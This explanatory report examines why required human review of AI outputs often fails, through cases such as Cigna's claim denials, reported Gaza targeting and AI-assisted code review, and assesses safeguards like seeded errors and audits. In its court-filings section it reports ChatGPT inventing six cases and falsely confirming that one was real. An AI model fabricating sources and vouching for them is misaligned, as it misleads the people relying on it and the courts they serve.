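Laws and company rules often require a person to approve an AI's output, but they rarely ensure that the person has time to check it. Suppose a reviewer must clear 500 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 58 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can check at most 120 cases, or 24%, and must approve the other 380 without looking.

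Suppose a reviewer must approve 500 AI outputs a day but has time to check only 120 properly. If the AI is right 99% of the time, about five of the 500 are wrong. If she picks her 120 at random and a proper check finds 80% of errors, she catches about one error a day and approves the other four. Better training would hardly help, because even perfect checks would catch only 24% of the errors. She could do better if she knew which cases were likely to be wrong. Otherwise, the employer would need just over four full-time reviewers, because checking all 500 properly takes 33 hours. An employer who hires only one has in effect decided to let most errors through, although the records will show that a person approved every case.

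Lack of time is only one reason required review fails. In several well-documented cases, incentives or misplaced trust seem to have mattered at least as much.

### Insurance denials at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in batches. A system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considered it appropriate. If the patient's condition was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and a Cigna doctor signed off. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

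At about 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. Patients then sued. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

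No court has yet decided which account is true. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, let part of the case continue, but the judge generally had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were correct. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge rejected Cigna's argument that it kept this promise as long as a medical director "pushes the button". However, he dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six patients. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026 and proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients' lawyers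 to ask to represent a wider group.

If ProPublica's account is right, incentives explain the lack of checking better than haste or trust does. Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor process a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. PxDx made them cheap to deny. Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would let it deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. The patient would bear the cost of a wrong denial, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

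This is a poor example of automation bias because, according to former employees, the doctors never saw the patients' records and so had no contrary evidence to overlook. Even a doctor who completely distrusted the system could have done little about it under the process the employees described.

Nobody outside Cigna knows how accurate PxDx was, and the answer depends on what counts as an error. The system may have applied the list perfectly and still rejected a claim for care the patient needed. For example, Cigna refused to pay $350 for one man's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. An independent doctor later read his medical record and judged the test necessary.

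Appeals are a poor guide to the error rate because patients appeal only 5% of denials. According to a letter from Congress to Cigna, quoted by ProPublica, about 80% of denials were overturned in a different process, in which insurers decide in advance whether to authorise a procedure. Even if 80% of PxDx appeals succeeded, Cigna would reverse only 4% of its denials, and nobody would have looked again at those that patients did not appeal.

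### Reported targeting decisions in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of armed groups as potential bombing targets. One of the officers said that they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). They reportedly did this although the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims, reported that Lavender's list included up to 37,000 people at one point.

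The Israeli military denies this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that its analysts must verify targets through independent examinations. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The military also says it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives.

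The central dispute is about what the analysts did, since an army could use a database as a list of targets without calling it one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

If the officers' account is true, Lavender was far from highly accurate. An error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The reported check, confirming that a target was male, would have missed nearly all of these errors because it could not identify men who had been wrongly marked. Spending more time on that check would have caught few additional errors.

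The reports describe officers both rushing and trusting the machine. The list was long, and the officers considered most of the people on it unimportant. According to Common Dreams, one source told +972 that officers at first checked that the machine was not making mistakes, but later came to rely on it. But the army had also reportedly approved using Lavender's lists without requiring officers to examine the underlying intelligence. If so, commanders had decided how little checking to require, and the officers' growing trust can explain only part of the failure.

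### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers who file invented citations often have enough time to check them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and cited six court decisions that did not exist. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. A colleague then signed the filing without looking up the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

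Schwartz told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. Misplaced trust seems to be the main reason he did not check them, since looking up a case in a legal database takes only minutes. His colleague did not check them either, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for years. Neither man had much to gain from skipping the check, because the other side's lawyers had good reason to look for the cases and report that they could not find them.

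These failures have continued despite the publicity. By late 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court cases involving material invented by AI, and the total has almost certainly grown since.

The database does not show how often lawyers miss such errors, because nobody knows how many filings contain properly checked AI research or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The chatbot that Schwartz used was also an unreliable source of case law, so his mistake was to treat an inaccurate system as accurate. Lawyers would have much better reason to trust a system that invented one citation in 1,000, and the remaining inventions could be harder to catch.

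### Code review when output doubles

Companies can also overload their reviewers by speeding up the work that comes before review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. Ten months later, the company had roughly reached the goal, and its own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

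Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
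| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Similarly, the reviewer with 500 cases can properly check only 120, however long the queue gets. If the percentages and volumes refer to the same months, the company had about two-thirds more pull requests with written human comments than before, but about nine times as many with no human review.

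Reviewers did not seem to be more lenient with AI code in particular. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review. After the company set its goal, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. The growing volume of work, and the company's decision to let software approve some changes, therefore explain the thinner review better than trust in AI does. (Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that individual reviewers became more approving of agents' code with experience.)

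*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in public code from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests written with AI, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors.

Code quality did not obviously suffer at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

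These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim, but they do not show that the lost review was unnecessary. The merge rate depends on reviewers' decisions, so it would stay high if they approved everything. Reversals require someone to notice a fault and choose to undo the change, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

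The reversal rate cannot show whether review still prevents rare, serious errors, because these would barely change the rate even if developers found all of them. Suppose developers normally reverse 2% of changes, and weaker review lets through one extra serious flaw in every 5,000 changes. Reversing every one of those flawed changes would raise the rate only to 2.02%.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

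People sometimes do catch a system's errors at work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016, a computer model has used county records to give calls a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made it show staff the wrong scores for some calls.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and found that the call screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

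The screeners had several advantages over the reviewers at Cigna. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the model did not use, and could look at the family's records. The errors also came from a technical fault, so they were probably not concentrated among the calls that were hardest for people to judge.

This study is good evidence against the view that people at work always defer to a computer. The screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may not have rejected most of them. A "wrong" score was one that the software had miscalculated, and even a correctly calculated score could misjudge the danger to a child. Because the score was only a rough prediction, screeners had good reason to keep using their own judgement. They might have checked less carefully if the system had been right 99% of the time.

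### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency Article 14 calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

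These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

A reviewer who is fully aware of automation bias may still have only 58 seconds per case. Skitka's team had told the students in the flight simulation that their aid could fail, but the students still followed its errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticises human oversight rules for describing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they realistically can. The problem is worse with AI agents, which can keep asking a user to approve their next step until the user stops reading the requests.

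Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, who have analysed how the Act treats automation bias, also see a gap in Article 6(3). According to ZDNet Korea's summary of their argument in *15%에 달하는 AI 시스템이 고위험...EU, 자동화 편향성 첫 법제화*, a system can escape the high-risk rules if it does not replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. A provider could therefore class its system as mere support even if its users follow it closely. The provider classifies the system itself, and it would be hard to prove afterwards how much the system had influenced anyone.

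Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output.

The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scored how likely someone was to repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

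This test is hard to apply to a highly accurate AI. A bank employee who approves 99% of an AI's recommendations without reading them is drawing strongly on the AI, but a colleague who investigates every case thoroughly may approve just as many. A court would need to know what each employee looked at and whether either could realistically have decided differently.

### State rules in the United States

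California law is stricter about who decides. Under a rule quoted in the Cigna ruling, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may refuse care as not medically necessary. An amendment that took effect in 2025 also bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. Arizona now requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

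Neither state sets a minimum time for a review, so courts and regulators have to decide when a review is too superficial to count. In the Cigna case, the judge thought that, if the allegations were true, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. A doctor who spends 58 seconds and glances at the file would be much harder to classify.

State rules also have limited reach because federal law overrides many state laws on how employers' health plans process claims. Laws that regulate insurance are an exception, and the judge let two patients go ahead with their claims under California law.

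Some states are also introducing human review for the AI their agencies use. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among those building stronger rules. He warns that review could become "procedural theater" if agencies reward speed and never measure whether officials can still spot errors. In his own research, tools that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time, and those people then became worse at noticing even obvious mistakes.

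### Do review rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required of them. He also argued that, by presenting ineffective oversight as a safeguard, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms.

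Requiring human review can lead officials to adopt a system they would otherwise reject, even if reviewers catch few of its errors. Suppose officials would reject a benefits system that wrongly refuses 10% of applicants, but might accept it if a caseworker had to approve every refusal. If the caseworker has time to catch only a tenth of the errors, the system still wrongly refuses 9% of applicants. Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, made a related point about Gaza in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, arguing that over-reliance on AI systems gives destruction a veneer of rationality.

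Green's second objection depends on what officials would have done without the review requirement. If they would have adopted the system anyway, even a weak reviewer might prevent some harm. If the system makes fewer errors than the caseworkers it replaces, there may also be good reasons to adopt it apart from review. The Allegheny screeners resisted some wrong scores, which is evidence against applying his first objection everywhere.

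Laux and Ruschemeier offer a more hopeful answer, which is to test whether a particular form of oversight works. They regard experiments as the best method, because researchers can measure how often people follow a system's errors under realistic conditions. Experiments would cost too much for every high-risk system, so they suggest a checklist based on current research as a cheaper alternative. (The next section covers ways to measure reviewers.)

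Testing overseers requires agreement on which outputs are wrong, and for some legal decisions no such agreement exists. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider has set 80% as the minimum for a fair result, the selection is unfair by that standard. But EU discrimination law depends heavily on context, and a court might find the selection lawful. An overseer who accepted it could therefore pass or fail the test depending on which standard the examiners used.

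A test must also specify how many correct outputs a reviewer may wrongly reject. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 as treating wrongly rejecting an AI's output as less serious than wrongly accepting one. This ranking makes sense when a rejection only leads to a second look, but it could do a lot of harm if rejection means withholding treatment that an accurate AI has correctly recommended. They also warn that measures against automation bias could create too much distrust of AI.

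Green also wants evidence, but before a government adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. The public and its representatives would then review the case for using it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas a general duty to provide oversight can leave people harmed by a decision to prove that the reviewer was not really checking.

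### Who answers for a missed error?

When an AI's error causes harm, the reviewer who approved the output is easy to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 passage quoted by The Straits Times, she describes how a person in a complex automated system can bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

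Suppose the reviewer with 500 cases a day approves a wrong output that a four-minute check would have exposed. She could not have opened all 500 files, and before the harm occurred she had no reason to pick that one. An investigator who looks only at that case may still reasonably conclude that she should have opened the file. Most of the responsibility seems to belong to whoever assigned her 500 cases a day.

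This reasoning doesn't excuse every reviewer. Schwartz chose to use ChatGPT and had both the time and a professional duty to look up the cases, so it seems fair that the court fined him and his colleague. Reviewers also don't always take the blame. The patients in the California case sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the denials.

Blame can also change how a reviewer works. If she wrongly overrides the AI, the mistake is clearly hers, but if she wrongly accepts its output, she can say that she followed a system that is right 99% of the time. She may therefore accept outputs she doubts, especially if each override needs a written explanation or a supervisor's approval. If her employer punishes missed errors severely, she could instead protect herself by objecting to anything slightly unusual.

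To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator would need to know how many cases the reviewer had that day, what information she could see and whether she had the authority to delay a decision. A log that records only her name and the time of approval would include none of this.

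## Which safeguards help reviewers catch errors?

A useful safeguard helps reviewers catch more of the AI's errors without leading them to wrongly override many more correct outputs. Because a highly accurate AI is usually right, even a small rise in the rate of wrong overrides can cancel out the benefit. Safeguards also take time, and hurried reviewers have little to spare.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

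In decide-first review, the reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the AI's answer, so the answer cannot anchor it. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three safeguards with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, and it was right for about 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, workers saw the suggestion at once. With the safeguards, they first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

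| | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing feature | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing features reduced over-reliance, but workers still did far better on the AI's errors when they had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gain on the AI's errors must have been offset by a loss on meals where the AI was right. The figures imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, though this is a rough estimate and the drop could be due to chance. But if an AI were right 99% of the time, even a one-point drop on the cases it got right would lose about ten correct answers in 1,000, while the gain on its errors would add only two.

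The three features did about equally well, so this experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested deciding first on its own with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing them.

The radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who decided first. On findings that experts tend to agree about, accuracy was as follows:

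| | AI's results shown at once | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |

At these rates, deciding first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance.

Deciding first also made little difference when the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported these findings 67% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% of the time if they decided first. They may have been taking more care over these findings anyway.

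Deciding before seeing the AI's diagnosis took no longer, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. However, the radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Deciding first therefore preserved their mistakes as well as their correct answers. These radiologists also found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, so staff might resist this way of working.

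Results were more encouraging in an experiment where twenty students searched simulated breast scans, 10% of which contained a cancer. The students saw a computer's marks either immediately or after giving a first answer. They missed 29% of cancers when the marks appeared immediately and 21% when they answered first, with no clear increase in false alarms.

The benefit of deciding first came from scans where the computer's mark was in the wrong place. Deciding first made no clear difference when the computer left a cancer unmarked, and it raised misses from 6% to 11% when the mark was correct. Even the benefit on misplaced marks is uncertain, because the students only had to say whether a cancer was present. A student fooled by a misplaced mark was therefore credited with finding the cancer elsewhere on the scan. Their second answers also took only about half a second, hardly long enough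 for a new search.

More recent evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing features failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had similarly found a clear benefit only among people who do enjoy it. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing features may have made automation bias worse.

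Deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems to help people who are short of time. In Swaroop's experiment with timers, people who answered first followed less of the poor advice, although they took longer over each puzzle. A reviewer who doesn't have that extra time can type in any answer to get past the screen. But even a hasty first answer gives the organisation a record, which it needs to count negative consultations, where a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice.

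### Showing less of the AI's answer

A gentler approach is to show the AI's answer only when the reviewer asks for it. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes two experiments in which students searched for a letter T among similar shapes. In the first, a computer marked likely targets from the start, and students often missed targets that it left unmarked, especially when targets were rare. In the second, 31 new students saw the computer's assessment of a shape only after clicking on it. The computer's misses no longer harmed their performance, and its assessments helped slightly when targets were rare.

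Both experiments compared the same students' results with and without the computer's help, so neither directly shows that hidden marks are better than visible ones. An experiment with simulated breast scans did compare the two. Twenty students either saw the marks at once or could ask for them after giving a first answer.

| | Marks shown at once | Marks on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
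| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

The students asked for the marks on only 34% of scans, so they often did not see correct ones. They had fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, and were no better overall at telling which scans contained cancer. A hurried reviewer might ask even less often and so lose much of the benefit of an accurate AI.

Another option is to show reviewers a message only when the AI suspects a problem. Four experiments tested this with a total of 152 volunteers, who checked simulated scans for cancer. Some saw a message only when the computer suspected cancer, while others also saw messages such as "Cancer Absent" on the remaining scans. Volunteers missed more cancers when every scan had a message, with no clear difference in false alarms.

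Leaving out the reassuring message takes none of the reviewer's time, so it should work as well when reviewers are rushed. Software that summarises patient files could likewise drop the green tick beside statements it rates as correct. But the computer in these experiments was right about only two-thirds of the scans. If a system is right 99% of the time, reviewers may come to find its silence as reassuring as a message.

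### Warnings and practice with failures

Telling people that a system can fail is easy, but a mild warning may not reduce their errors. In one experiment with simulated scans, 20 volunteers read that a computer's marks could cause them to miss a cancer, while 20 others read that the marks were very helpful. Both groups made about the same number of errors.

A second experiment used stronger language. Half of the volunteers read that the computer's marks were often wrong and should be ignored, and the rest read that the marks were accurate and should be used. The warned group had fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place. They missed no more cancers than the other group when the mark was correct, so they still seemed to benefit from the computer's help. However, the warning had no clear effect on how often they missed cancers that the computer left unmarked.

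When only 10% of scans contained a cancer, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer clearly reduced misses, so there is no good evidence that it helps reviewers catch cancers when they are rare. The experiments also had no group with neutral instructions, so some of the difference may have come from encouraging the other group to trust the marks. If an AI is 99% accurate, telling reviewers that it is often wrong would be false.

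Warning people about errors worked better in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), where participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may be better at both checking and choosing.

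Reviewers may check an AI's advice more thoroughly if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been told about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some received wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the aid could make mistakes. The first group later checked more of the plant's readings before accepting the aid's advice, but still did not check everything they should have.

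This training takes no time during the review itself, but reviewers who learn to check more readings need time to check them. The effect may also fade if reviewers see months of correct outputs after a single afternoon of errors, and a session lasting a few hours can't show whether it does.

### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight simulation again to test the effect of accountability. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not.

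Kupfer and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling people they were responsible for a hiring decision did not make them check more. The results may differ because Skitka's students expected to have to account for their actions. An on-screen reminder that reviewers are responsible changes little if nobody ever asks them about an approval.

Accountability will push reviewers towards approving quickly if a manager asks about speed every week and about accuracy only after a disaster. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and not choosing overseers who benefit when an output is approved. They did not test these proposals.

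An organisation could also ask reviewers for a written reason whenever they disagree with the AI, as Fogliato and colleagues suggest for critical findings on which the AI is very confident. This might prevent careless overrides, but it makes objecting more work than accepting. Workers in Beck's study reported fewer errors when they had to supply a correction. A button that sends a doubtful case to a colleague without requiring an explanation would make objecting easier.

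### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. In the meal experiment, workers who immediately saw the AI's suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much people stood to earn. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze.

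This fits the cost-benefit rule described earlier. An explanation is useful if it makes checking take less effort or makes the check more likely to expose an error. A paragraph about why an AI approved an invoice doesn't help in either way if the clerk still has to open the invoice. Showing a picture of the relevant line beside the payment makes the check easier and errors more likely to be found.

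An AI summary of a patient's file can link each sentence to the passage it came from, so the reviewer can check a dose in seconds instead of searching forty pages. The links would not help her notice an allergy that the summary left out, because there would be no sentence to click on. To help her catch omissions, a simple program, rather than the AI, could list all the allergies and current drugs in the file, separate from the summary.

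Of the changes to the review screen, this one should keep the most benefit under time pressure, because it saves time. But showing more information does not always speed up review. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, a more transparent system improved decisions but did not make up for a shorter time limit.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are known errors that an organisation places in the review queue. Airport security uses the same idea, called threat image projection. X-ray software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the item see a message that it was a test, and those who let the bag through see a message identifying what they missed.

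Seeded errors make errors less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and they let an organisation measure reviewers' detection rate. For example, if a reviewer handles 2,000 cases containing 10 real AI errors and her employer adds 100 seeded errors, she has 110 errors to find instead of 10.

| | Without seeds | With 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to review | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| Cases with an error | 0.5% | 5.2% |
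| Errors available for measuring detection | 10, if someone finds them all | 100 |
| Margin around a measured detection rate of 70% | 28 points | 9 points |

The margin is the usual 95% margin for a proportion:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured detection rate and *n* is the number of known errors. With only 10 errors, a reviewer who measures at 70% could really be catching half of them or nearly all of them. The 100 seeds narrow the range to roughly 61–79%. Estimates for each kind of error are much less precise, with a margin of about 20 points if there are five kinds and 20 seeds of each.

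If a proper check takes four minutes, the seeds add nearly seven hours of work. In that time, the reviewer could check another 100 real cases, which would contain half an error on average. So seeding is a good use of her time only if it makes her more alert or leads her employer to change something.

Seeded errors can also make her object too often. Suppose her d' is 2 in the signal detection formula from the section on rare errors, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. The best criterion for a 0.5% error rate would catch about 5% of errors and flag almost no correct outputs. If she shifts to the best criterion for a 5.2% error rate, she catches about 33%, or roughly three more of the 10 real errors, but also flags about 14 more correct outputs. If she changes those correct outputs on the spot, the extra catches are worthwhile only if each prevents about five times as much harm as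 a spoiled output causes. If a flag only leads to a second look, false alarms do much less harm.

The evidence that seeding known targets improves detection comes mostly from laboratory search tasks. Short periods of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms. Becker's team found that known targets mainly helped people find other targets of the same kind.

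That last finding supports the most serious objection to seeding, that reviewers may learn to spot the seeds and not the real errors. If the same 20 fake invoices keep coming back, a clerk might catch 90% of them but only 40% of the AI's real errors. Her employer would then estimate her detection rate at 90%, with a margin of error of only 6 points, when the true rate is 40%. Adding more seeds of the same kind would narrow the margin without making the estimate more accurate.

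An organisation can make planted errors harder to recognise by basing them on real AI errors from past cases, changing the details and retiring each one after a few uses. It could also ask experienced reviewers to tell planted errors from real ones, and replace any they identify. But a collection of past errors leaves out those that nobody noticed, so the measured detection rate will probably be too high.

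Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a seeded error could take a break, change tasks or get more training. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work towards it. A clerk whose pay depends on catching seeded errors has a strong reason to learn what they look like.

Seeding errors in live work carries a further risk, because an invented drug dose left in a patient's file could do the kind of harm the review is meant to prevent. The software must remove every seeded error before the output takes effect.

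### Random audits

In a random audit, a second person with plenty of time rechecks a random sample of the outputs that the first reviewer approved. Unlike seeded errors, any errors in the sample are real and can be of kinds that nobody has thought of.

But audits measure the detection rate poorly when errors are rare. If the reviewer catches seven of the 10 real errors, three remain among nearly 2,000 approved outputs. An audit of 100 approved outputs would find 0.15 errors on average, even if the auditor never missed one. An auditor would have to recheck about 20,000 outputs to find 30 missed errors.

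Seeds and audits therefore work better together. Seeds give a usable estimate within weeks. Audits uncover real errors slowly, but those errors show whether the seeds are realistic. Neither method measures the wrong override rate, which requires an auditor to recheck the outputs that the reviewer changed. There are usually few of these, so rechecking them is easy.

An organisation can also watch for warning signs in its logs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers spend no more time on complex cases than on simple ones, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs take almost no effort to collect, but the organisation can't tell from them whether a quick approval was wrong.

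### Sending people the right cases

Routing only some cases to reviewers gives them more time for each. Suppose software selects the 200 of the 2,000 outputs that the AI is least certain about, and these contain six of its 10 errors. The reviewer can then spend ten times as long on each case, and 3% of the cases contain errors instead of 0.5%.

The four errors the AI was confident about then take effect without review. Language models could make many more of these confident errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models cannot reliably express uncertainty, and that their certainty is harder to calculate than that of earlier predictive systems. Xu's results, described earlier, also suggest that an AI's confidence may do little to show which cases people can help with.

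Random audits cover part of this gap because they can expose a widespread fault, but they are unlikely to stop a single disastrous error. If an auditor rechecks 90 of the 1,800 outputs that nobody reviewed, the sample has only a 19% chance of including any of the four errors. But if a supplier changes its invoices and the AI starts getting 5% of these outputs confidently wrong, the same audit has a 99% chance of including at least one error.

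An organisation can also catch some of those single errors by routing cases according to how much harm a mistake could do. A company might have a person check every payment above $10,000, however confident the AI is. The company has to get the amount from somewhere other than the AI, and it has to use the amount leaving the account, not the amount on the invoice. If the AI misreads a $500 invoice as $50,000 and the company sorts payments by the $500 that a separate program extracted, nobody checks the $50,000 payment.

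The best evidence for routing comes from the MASAI breast screening trial, which used an AI's risk scores to reduce radiologists' reading workload and still found more cancers. But at least one person read every scan, and the AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial does not show what would happen if low-risk cases went unread.

### Second readers, workload limits and rotation

An independent second reader gives each error another chance to be caught. If each reader catches 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. But some errors are hard for almost any reader to spot. Suppose a fifth of all errors are impossible for either reader to spot, and each reader catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only 79%.

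Laboratory results mostly support having two people search together. Wolfe's group found no benefit, but in a later experiment with simulated breast scans, pairs missed fewer rare cancers than individuals did. Pairs in the same room were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while pairs in separate rooms caught more because, between them, they were more willing to report a rare target.

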